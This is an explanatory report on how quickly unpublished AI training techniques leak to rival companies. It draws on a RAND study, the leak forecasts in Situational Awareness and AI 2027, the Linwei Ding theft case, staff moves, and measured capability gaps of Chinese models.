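# How quickly algorithmic secrets leak from one AI company to rivals

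## What is an algorithmic secret, and how does it leave a company?

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or piece of know-how that materially improves AI systems. Companies build large AI models from computing power (compute), data, and algorithms, which are the methods for turning compute and data into a working model. A company with enough money can buy chips, but methods mostly come from experiments. A company that finds a good method and keeps it secret can train a better model than a rival with the same chips, or an equal model for less money.

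Such secrets leak when researchers publish papers, change employers or talk to friends at other firms. They also leak when outsiders study the products and, occasionally, when someone steals files. The time a secret takes to reach a rival, whether across San Francisco or in China, limits how far ahead a discovery can put the company that made it. Few people have tried to measure that time directly, and figures that appear to measure it often measure something else, so the terms need some care.

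### Techniques and weights

The most detailed account of these secrets is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American nonprofit research organisation RAND. It sets out what a company would have to protect and against whom, and sorts the secrets, which it calls "algorithmic insights", by the stage at which each technique is used.

Some techniques change the model's original training run. The standard example is the transformer, a network design that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once instead of reading them in order, as older designs did. This lets many chips share the work. Other techniques are used after that run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they preferred. This costs little compared with the original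 training run and makes the model far more useful. The remaining techniques are used when the finished model runs, which engineers call inference. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large one checks them, which is faster than having the large model write every word.

These examples all come from the open literature, so they show what sort of thing a secret is but not what any company is hiding today. RAND's definition includes the working implementation as well as the idea, and excludes raw data, textbook knowledge and the trained models.

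Algorithmic secrets differ from trained models. A model's weights are the file of learned numbers that makes it up, and a thief with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without doing any research. A company can keep the file on a few guarded servers, but a technique is in code, slides, chat logs and the memory of everyone who works with it, and it may take only a few sentences to explain. A technique also remains useful beyond any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a rival who had learned of RLHF before its inventors described it in public. The rival would have gained no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

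A rival needs compute, data and good engineers to use a stolen training method. Without them, the method is worth little, except perhaps as something to sell to a company that has them. Algorithmic secrets and model weights are also not entirely separate assets, since anyone who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

### What makes a secret hard to keep

The most obvious factor in how easily a secret leaks is its size. An employee can leave with a tuning trick in their head without meaning to, but nobody memorises a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The number of people with access also matters, and companies can limit it only so far, because the people who run the training have to know a technique to use it. Another factor is where the secret is kept. Hackers can't steal a method that exists only in two researchers' heads, though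 a rival can hire the researchers, and a method written into shared code can leak either way. Finally, some techniques can be detected from outside. A product's speed and answers may hint at its architecture, whereas a trick that steadies a training run may leave no visible trace.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer, for example, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their scheme for categorising the expert discussions also includes knowledge of what does *not* work, which can spare a rival months of failed experiments and takes very little time to pass on.

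A secret can also lose its value without leaking, when a better technique replaces it or another company discovers it independently. Some techniques give an advantage for weeks and others for years. Independent discovery makes leaks hard to measure, because in both cases outsiders see only that company B has a technique some months after company A. Unless B's researchers explain where they got it, they may have learned it through a leak, discovered it independently, or heard a rumour that it was possible and then worked it out themselves.

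### Leak lag, adoption lag and capability gap

Three different stretches of time are easy to confuse. An invented example keeps them apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Researchers at company A discover a training technique |
| 1 May 2027 | A releases a model trained with it |
| 1 July 2027 | Researchers at company B learn enough to use the technique |
| 1 March 2028 | B releases a model trained with it, which scores the same on tests as A's model of May 2027 |

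The *leak lag* is the time from the discovery inside A to the day B knows enough to use it, which here is six months. The *adoption lag* is the time B then needs to test the technique and to train and release a model that uses it, which here is eight months. The *capability gap* is the time by which B's best model trails A's on tests. On 1 March 2028 B reaches the level that A reached on 1 May 2027, so the gap is ten months. In this example, the gap equals the leak lag plus the adoption lag, minus the four months A took to turn the discovery into a product.

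Outsiders see only the two release dates, so they can work out the ten-month gap but not the leak lag. The gap would be the same if B had heard of the technique on the first day and then spent fourteen months finding enough chips. Export controls on chips can therefore lengthen a capability gap without lengthening the leak lag. With much more compute, B might also close the gap by matching A's model without ever learning the technique.

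### What a lag is worth in compute

A lag in algorithms has a price in compute. Better algorithms reach the same performance with less computing, so a company with older algorithms can make up the difference by using more. If algorithms improve *g*-fold a year, a lag of *L* months is worth

*g*^(*L*/12)

in compute. For *g*, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, over which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That comes to roughly a threefold gain a year. At that rate a company six months behind on algorithms needs about 1.7 times the leader's compute to train an equally good model, and a company twelve months behind needs three times as much. They also put the growth of training compute for leading models at about fivefold a year, which means that a company able to buy chips at that pace could make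 good a twelve-month lag in algorithms with about eight months of extra growth.

The formula gives the extra compute a rival needs if it lags the leader in every technique. A company that lacks a single technique needs only enough extra compute to make up for that one, and rivals can use whatever the leader publishes. Suppose that published and secret work each supplied half of a year's progress, each multiplying efficiency by about 1.7. A rival twelve months behind on only the secret work would then need about 1.7 times the leader's compute, rather than three times.

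The result also depends heavily on *g*, and the threefold figure describes a period that ended in 2023. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, six months of progress would be equivalent to 3.2 times the compute. *L* has to be the lag in algorithms rather than the capability gap, because the capability gap also reflects a shortage of chips.

### Publication and products

Companies disclose some algorithmic secrets deliberately, by publishing them. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and any rival could then read how it worked. This shows that a very important technique can reach the whole field at once, without rivals hiring anyone or stealing anything. The publication date alone doesn't give the leak lag, though, because the lag is measured from the discovery. A company can publish an idea but withhold the code and settings that make it work at scale, which RAND's definition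 also counts as secrets. If a company stops publishing, its secrets can still leave by other routes.

Releasing a product is another way secrets get out. Anyone who used the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could see that the approach existed and that it worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to researchers who used ordinary customer access to recover the embedding matrices of OpenAI models, the tables of numbers that link words to the model's internal calculations. This shows that a company can keep its model on its own servers and still give away an exact piece of it. But these matrices are part of the model's weights and don't reveal how OpenAI trained it. Experts disagreed widely about how much more such methods could extract. A rival can also train its own model on a product's answers, a practice called distillation, which passes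 on capability without revealing how the first company achieved it.

### Talk between rivals

Informal talk leaves few records, and the best-documented case comes from the steel industry, which is very different from AI. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces. Ten of the eleven firms routinely traded proprietary know-how with other producers, sometimes with direct competitors. The eleventh was included only because the others had named it as the exception.

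In this trade, an engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference who worked at another firm. The other engineer judged what the information was worth. He withheld anything vital to his own firm and shared what was useful but not crucial, on the understanding that he could ask for something later. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free.

One steel minimill kept a minor rolling technique secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, because no other minimill could make a particular shape. It apparently lost the secret when its production people explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

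A secret can therefore last for years in an industry where rivals often talk, and then be lost in an afternoon. It is harder to judge how far this applies to AI. von Hippel relied on managers' accounts, mostly given by telephone, and his pilot interviews in other industries found the same kind of sharing to be common among aerospace firms but rare or absent among fabricators of powdered metals. If AI researchers follow the steelmakers' rule, small improvements will spread quickly between companies, but researchers won't deliberately share the most important ones. The rolling technique got out because someone judged its importance differently from the sales department.

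### Staff moves and lawsuits

People who change jobs take what they know with them, and researchers at the leading AI companies often change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists several prominent moves from 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic.

Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* counts 51 moves by named researchers directly from one leading AI developer to another between January 2025 and 27 August 2026, or about two and a half a month. Thirteen were from OpenAI to Meta, most of them around the launch of Meta's new laboratory in June 2025. Two researchers moved in January 2026 and again that August. The count is very rough, because software compiled it from public web pages, some of them poor sources, and nobody at Keenable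 checked the result. It also leaves out anyone whose move never made the news, which probably includes most of the engineers who know how a training run works in practice.

Even a perfect count would measure only the opportunities for secrets to leak. Shazeer, who has deep knowledge of Google's methods, now works for a competitor, but no public record shows what he has told his new colleagues. The legal limits are also unclear. A confidentiality agreement can forbid a researcher to take files or repeat a specific secret, but it can hardly make anyone forget which experiments failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not recognise that something they know is a secret.

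Companies have begun to sue over this. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the trend to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI technology. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, written by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk for the law firm Fenwick, describes a common pattern in the complaints, in which an employee takes material in the last days of a job, hides it and goes straight to a competitor.

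Apple's suit against OpenAI is different because it concerns what happens before anyone is hired. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. The allegation is unproven, and because Apple makes phones and chips as well as AI models, a verdict in its favour would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had obtained an algorithm.

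### Theft

The theft with the fullest public record took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer at a young Chinese company, then began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He resigned in December 2023.

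In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, let the theft counts stand but threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria said the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing (MLex,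 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case is weaker evidence that AI secrets flow to China than people often take it to be. The files described Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Some of that software comes close to what RAND would call a training technique, but most of the material was chip and data-centre design, and none of the trade secrets that the Justice Department lists is a method for making a model learn better. The conviction proves that one insider could copy files for most of a year and stay in the job for months afterwards. But it doesn't show that any Chinese company trained a better model as a result, so it can't be used to measure a leak lag.

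Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Ding indictment as their example of the risk from former employees, which suggests how few public cases there are. Their ranking of the dangers rests on expert judgement. Twenty specialists took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten by correspondence, and eight people gave longer interviews. The study lists 44 routes by which an outsider could obtain a company's techniques without permission, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new routes matter mainly because people can see a technique or talk about it. They include former employees and conversations steered by someone with a motive. The specialists rated how feasible each route would be for five grades of attacker, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to the best-funded state agencies.

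The panel worried most about human sources, such as bribery, blackmail, planted job candidates, and employees who say too much at a conference or party. They thought even amateurs could exploit some of these routes, including former employees. The ratings cover whether an attacker could succeed, not how often it happens or how many months it takes. The panel's make-up may also have affected the ratings, since three of its twenty members specialised in attacks through human sources and only one was an AI researcher.

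## What do Situational Awareness and AI 2027 predict about leaks?

The two best-known forecasts of leaks both predict that American algorithmic secrets will reach China easily, but neither estimates how long that will take. One is in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. The other is in Romeo Dean's April 2025 supplement to a scenario called AI 2027.

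### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner writes that AI companies published almost everything until about 2022, including the basic idea of training ever larger transformers on internet text and many of the refinements. Then the leading companies stopped publishing, and nearly all progress began to happen inside them. He also thought the unpublished work was becoming more important. Companies were running out of internet text to train on, a limit he calls the data wall, and he expected them to get past it with new methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and synthetic data, which is training material that models write. Companies were already developing these methods in 2024, so he argued that the secrets needed strong protection years before the weights did.

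He saw almost no protection for secrets at the leading companies. Across them, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks or internal barriers. Employees stored material on online services that are easy to hack and talked about their work at parties. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on a Google paper to offer them senior jobs. He concluded that within 12 to 24 months, leaks from American companies would give China the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

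Those 12 to 24 months are the period in which Aschenbrenner expected companies both to make the breakthroughs and to lose them, not the lag between the two. He wrote that the loss would follow "promptly", which implies a lag of perhaps days or weeks. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading American AI research every night, which would make the lag a single day. Neither man gives evidence of such downloads. Aschenbrenner does give evidence that theft would be easy, but this can't establish how often anyone tries it or how soon a rival puts the results to use.

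*Situational Awareness* doesn't treat leaks as inevitable. It notes that quantitative trading firms keep their secrets, even though an employee could tell a competitor enough in an hour to wipe out the firm's advantage. It also argues that probably only dozens of people at an AI company need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. The essay's forecast of leaks therefore applies to companies whose security stays as it was in 2024.

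### What kept secrets would be worth

Aschenbrenner estimated that well-kept secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. He put the improvement in algorithms at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2, which is close to the threefold gain that RAND cites. At that rate, two years of progress that no rival learns of or rediscovers is worth 10 times the compute, and four years is worth 100 times. If companies publish half of that progress, each lead is worth much less.

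| Lead in algorithms | Worth in compute if all progress stays secret | Worth in compute if half stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 4 years | 100 times | 10 times |

The estimate is consistent with the other assumptions in Situational Awareness, which expected American companies to be years ahead if they could defend their secrets. The estimate could also have been higher, for two reasons. The half order of magnitude leaves out what the essay calls unhobbling, meaning changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as giving it tools. And if more compute really can't get a company past the data wall, no number of chips would make up for not having the method that can.

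Even the lower figures would matter in practice. Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls on chips raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies perhaps threefold. At the rate of algorithmic progress he estimates, one year of leaked secrets would offset that increase. But the hundredfold figure assumes that nobody in China has the same ideas for four years, which is a strong assumption in a field where many well-funded groups work on the same problems.

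### What had leaked by June 2026

The period covered by Aschenbrenner's prediction ended in June 2026. Nobody has publicly proved that a Chinese company trained a model with an unpublished technique taken from an American one. Aschenbrenner cites Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, but they happened before he made the prediction, and the stolen files mostly concerned chips and data centres.

This silence is weak evidence that he was wrong, because a successful spy and the company that benefits both have reason to keep quiet. Aschenbrenner notes that the unknown software flaws states collect for hacking stay undetected for seven years on average. Google's security didn't detect Ding's copying as it happened, and Aschenbrenner thinks Ding was caught only because he was careless.

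Outsiders could still get in. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts, reached the company's internal code, and left a harmless proposed change as proof, as Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. If a startup could do this, a state agency very probably could too, but the break-in is not evidence that one had.

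The progress of Chinese companies doesn't show whether the secrets leaked either. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a review on the Effective Altruism Forum written partly with AI, marks one of Aschenbrenner's related predictions as wrong. He had expected openly available models to fall behind and secret algorithms to give America a lasting lead, but the review puts the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind. It doesn't grade his leak forecast. Aschenbrenner had also written that American companies would be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", so a small gap is what he would expect if the secrets had leaked.

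The small gap is also what we would expect if secrets hadn't leaked and Chinese companies had found other ways to keep up. The scorecard credits DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with real innovations in model design. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter rules against them, blames distillation and the evasion of export controls, neither of which requires an algorithmic secret to leak. Since the gap fits all these explanations, it can't confirm the forecast, and Aschenbrenner named no specific technique whose spread anyone could check.

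### How Dean grades security

Dean's forecast is easier to check because he put numbers and dates on it. It supports the scenario in *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research while a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, tries to keep up. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were later. Co-author Eli Lifland said in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the team tried to get the most important points right, then filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. Dean's numbers are likewise best read as one plausible path.

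Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) starts from a five-level scale that RAND drew up for the security of model weights. A company is at a given level if it has a 95% chance of keeping out that level's attackers. At level 3, these are criminal groups, disgruntled employees and industrial spies with up to $1 million. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of intelligence agencies, with up to $10 million each. Level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which may spend $1 billion and employ about a thousand people.

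Dean splits this into two scales. The scale for weights measures whether an attacker could copy the model within two months. The scale for algorithmic secrets uses a hypothetical document containing the most useful things the company learned in the past month, written in 10 kilobytes (KB) of plain text, or about 1,700 words. The company passes if the attacker gets no more than 1 KB of it, or about 170 words. Because the test covers only the past month's work, a company that fails it can lose ideas while they are still new. This is the closest Dean comes to a leak lag, but the test measures only what an attacker could obtain, not how long a rival would need to understand it.

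The small size of secrets is central to Dean's argument. He writes that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, and compares 1 KB a month with 2 terabytes (TB). The correct ratio is two billion, since 2 TB is 2 × 10^12 bytes and 1 KB is 10^3, and this makes his point stronger. A company can slow the theft of a huge file by restricting the fast connections out of its data centres, and he expects companies to reach level 3 for weights largely by doing so. Those restrictions don't stop an employee from memorising 1 KB of text, which is about 170 words.

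### The forecast for 2024 to 2027

Dean's table gives these figures for the leading American company. "People with access" means employees authorised to see more than a tenth of the top 20 KB of the past 30 days' sensitive information. "Compromised" employees are actively leaking it to China, as spies or under coercion.

| Date | Level for weights | Level for secrets | People with access | Compromised |
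|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

In 2025 Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important secrets, and he expected companies to change little before 2027. In AI 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model early that year, which prompts the American government to step in. By then AI systems are doing much of the research, so the company can deny most of its staff access to the secrets. The improvement in secrets security depends heavily on restricting access this way. If AI takes longer to replace researchers, the company can't cut access from 2,000 people to 300 in four months without crippling its own work.

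The document gives inconsistent dates for the last step. Its table puts secrets at level 5 in December 2027, but its text has the company reaching that level in 2028, after another three to six months of work.

In the scenario, China's AI capabilities are about six months behind before the theft and only a few months behind afterwards. Dean puts the number of people leaking secrets throughout 2025 and 2026 at between 5 and 20, so the Chinese company presumably hears of many techniques soon after their discovery. Most of the six-month gap must then come from something other than slow leaks, such as adoption lag, a shortage of chips or secrets the spies fail to pass on. Dean doesn't say how much each contributes.

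### How likely is a spy?

Dean assumes that about 0.5% of people with access were compromised in 2024, rising to 1% in 2026. He says the 0.5% rate roughly matches the share of spies among the thousand most important employees of the Manhattan Project. He expects the rate to stay roughly constant in 2027 because he thinks tighter controls on staff will offset a greater Chinese effort to recruit them.

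If each of *n* people is independently compromised with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.5%, the chance of at least one spy is 63% among 200 people and 39% among 100. Dean's table has no spies left among the last 100, which is the most likely outcome at that rate but not a safe assumption. One spy would usually be enough for a company to fail his test, because everyone with access can see more than 2 KB of important material. To have a 95% chance of no spy among 100 people, a company would need to cut the rate to about 0.05%, a tenth of what he assumes. Even if it restricted a breakthrough to 50 people, in line with Aschenbrenner's "dozens", the chance of a spy would be 22% at Dean's rate.

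The calculations treat people as independent, which is a simplification. For example, a spy can recruit a colleague, which would put more spies in some companies and none in others. The 0.5% rate matters more, and Dean has a second source for it. At an online session in January 2025, he asked security professionals how likely it was that a group of 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government had selected them to avoid this. The average answer was 51%, which implies a rate of about 0.36% per person. The average answer for a Chinese project was 32%.

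Only ten people took part in that session, nine of whom responded. An earlier workshop in Berkeley, in November 2024, had 30 participants, of whom 27 answered. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach level 5 for weights without both government help and a law requiring or strongly encouraging it.

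The January group gave a 41.5% chance that OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, would meet level 5 standards before 2028. Dean raised this because AI progresses faster in the scenario and the government gets involved sooner, and he forecast level 5 for weights by the end of 2027. None of the published poll questions covers when a company would reach level 5 for secrets. Dean says secrets should be significantly harder to defend than weights, so it is odd that his table has both reaching level 5 in the same month.

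### Criticism and record so far

Some readers objected that the scenario lets China steal the weights only once, even though China already has insiders in place and could also distil the American models through ordinary customer access. A co-author replied that a second theft had been a toss-up. The team left it out partly because the Americans could quickly make another theft harder, and partly because China was by then only two or three months behind and had less to gain. An outside reader of the draft agreed that Dean had neglected distillation, but thought it made only a moderate difference. These objections concern the scenario's capability gap and mostly don't affect its forecast for secrets, because distillation doesn't reveal the method behind a model.

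In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The post found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that the top American companies were zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine in the scenario. Quick leaks could produce a gap that small, but so could several companies pursuing the same ideas independently. The post doesn't discuss the security levels.

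There is a little outside evidence on those levels. Security assessments in December 2026 reportedly placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3 on RAND's scale (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). If the assessors used the original scale, which covers weights, both companies are behind Dean's forecast of level 3 for that month. He forecast only level 2 for secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer some support for that forecast, because they think most leading developers might already be taking the measures that levels 1 and 2 require. But that is a guess about typical practice, and no one has published a test of any company against Dean's 1 KB standard.

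Dean's timetable for 2027 allows four months to get from level 3 to level 5, which looks very fast given RAND's description of those levels. Level 3 requires programmes against insider threats and a formal system for classifying information, both of which a company could start immediately. Levels 4 and 5 require isolated, shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of this may need government help, and that full implementation might be years away.

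The AI Futures Project has since revised its view of the pace of AI, but it still considers security weak. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Dean, estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. They expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If a company trains such a system soon, they think China could probably steal the training method and possibly the weights. As in 2025, they consider secrets easier to steal than weights, but they still don't estimate how long the theft would take. If AI is ahead of the scenario while security is level with it or behind, companies will have less time to secure their secrets than Dean allowed.

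## How long have advances taken to reach rivals?

The closest thing to a direct measurement of how quickly secrets reach rivals comes from outside AI. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what the new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

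The one-year figure is closer to the time a secret takes to leak, because it covers learning how a competitor does something, not just that it does it. But a firm can often buy a rival's new product and take it apart, which it can't do with a method for training AI.

Studies that measure to a later point find much longer lags. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traced citations between firms and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after the second firm has worked with an idea and written about it, so these figures include time that Mansfield's leave out.

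### Dated cases in AI

Outsiders can at least partly check the dates of a few AI advances. The measured lag before rivals get the same advance can vary widely, depending on which event it is counted from.

| Advance | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | November 2023: OpenAI has an early version | January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 | 14 months |
| Reasoning models | September 2024: OpenAI releases o1 | January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 | 4 months |
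| Reasoning models | September 2024: OpenAI announces o1 | Anthropic gets its own version working (hearsay) | 2 weeks |
| AlphaFold 2 | Late 2020: Google DeepMind shows its results | July 2021: academics publish RoseTTAFold | 7 months |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | DeepMind's discovery, date unknown | Some time before DeepMind publishes in 2022 | Unknown |

The November 2023 date comes from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders, 2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post says that OpenAI's reasoning project, Q*, existed by then and that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 on some tests, so if OpenAI made the discovery that November, DeepSeek's leak lag was at most roughly 14 months. The four months between the releases of o1 and R1 are a capability gap. DeepSeek could have learned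 of the technique before o1 came out, learned it from o1 itself, or developed it independently.

The two-week figure is a rumour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, repeats it in a footnote to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) and calls it plausible. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so if the rumour is true, Anthropic took about five more months to turn a working method into a product. Buck and Anders heard another rumour, that OpenAI had wrongly assumed the other companies already knew the technique. If so, a very valuable secret lasted most of a year, even though staff at these companies know one another. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's view that such secrets leak almost at once.

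AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a clearer case of copying from public hints. The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew its general design, but DeepMind published the exact architecture and training tricks only on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. Epoch AI reads RoseTTAFold's accuracy off a chart as 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, on a standard measure of how well a predicted shape fits the real one. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 chips, so the academics probably spent most of the seven months it took them working out what to build. A small team with modest hardware could come close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy without any leaked secrets.

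The Chinchilla scaling laws describe how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the laws before DeepMind published them, but don't say how long before or how those people found out. The laws could have leaked, but rediscovery is at least as likely, because OpenAI researchers had published earlier scaling laws in 2020 and several of them went on to found Anthropic. None of these cases is a proven leak from one company to another.

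### Redwood's estimate of what insiders know

Buck also estimated the advantage of being an insider. He would be indifferent between a job at a leading AI company, with the private information it brings, and knowing now everything he would otherwise know in about 2.5 months. The median answer from the company employees he asked was similar, though he says a proper survey would be welcome.

The 2.5-month estimate can't be used for how long algorithmic secrets take to reach rivals, because it concerns information that helps make AI safe. Buck thinks insiders' largest advantage is knowing how companies train models to behave well and how those companies make decisions. Next is early knowledge of what new models can do, which is worth less than it used to be because companies now release models soon after training them. He ranks secret algorithms last, since few have mattered for safety. A trick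 that halved the cost of training would therefore count for little in the estimate, even though a rival would value it highly.

Researchers occasionally tell Buck things that sound like important company secrets, and he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another. This resembles the trading of know-how that von Hippel found among steelmakers. Buck doesn't say how old the secrets are when he hears them. Companies also keep some projects from their own staff, so a rival that hires one engineer won't learn everything. Still, Buck guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of the information that a chief executive has and an outside researcher lacks.

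### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

Capability gaps are easier to measure, because measuring them requires only test scores and release dates. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and tracks both Chinese models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including those in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The blogger scaling01 compared two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published a joint report with a newer figure for hacking skills.

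| Source | Models that trail | Gap behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index, 1.2 to 1.6 on another |
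| House Homeland Security Committee | Zhipu's newest model, September 2026 | About 5 months, in writing software exploits |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, using tests chosen in advance, some of them private. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, which were too easy to separate them. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%.

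CAISI combines such results by giving each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the scores, then finds when an American model first had the same *θ*. Epoch AI uses a similar method. With either method, a hard test can separate models that an easy one can't, but the result still depends on which skills the tests cover.

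How far Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, trails American models depends on the task. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead after it beat American models at building web pages. The index that puts K3 less than two months behind gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would make sense if American models refused to write attack code for the people copying them.

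All the figures in the table measure back from a rival's present level to the date the leaders reached it. The gap can also be measured forward, from a leader's advance to the date rivals match it. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match the overall ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The House committees report that, according to an American developer, Zhipu's model reached a comparable level at writing exploits after only five months. That comparison covers one skill, and American developers have a commercial interest in warnings about Chinese models. Gaps measured from release dates also leave out the time a model is available only inside the company. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it.

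Some published gaps measure performance rather than time. In October 2026 *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published by the state-run China Daily, put the difference at around 3%, the lowest on record. Scores don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch's four-month lag for open models corresponds to eight points on its index, but about the same distance separates GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Expectations for the gap also vary. In late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

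### Why a capability gap isn't a leak lag

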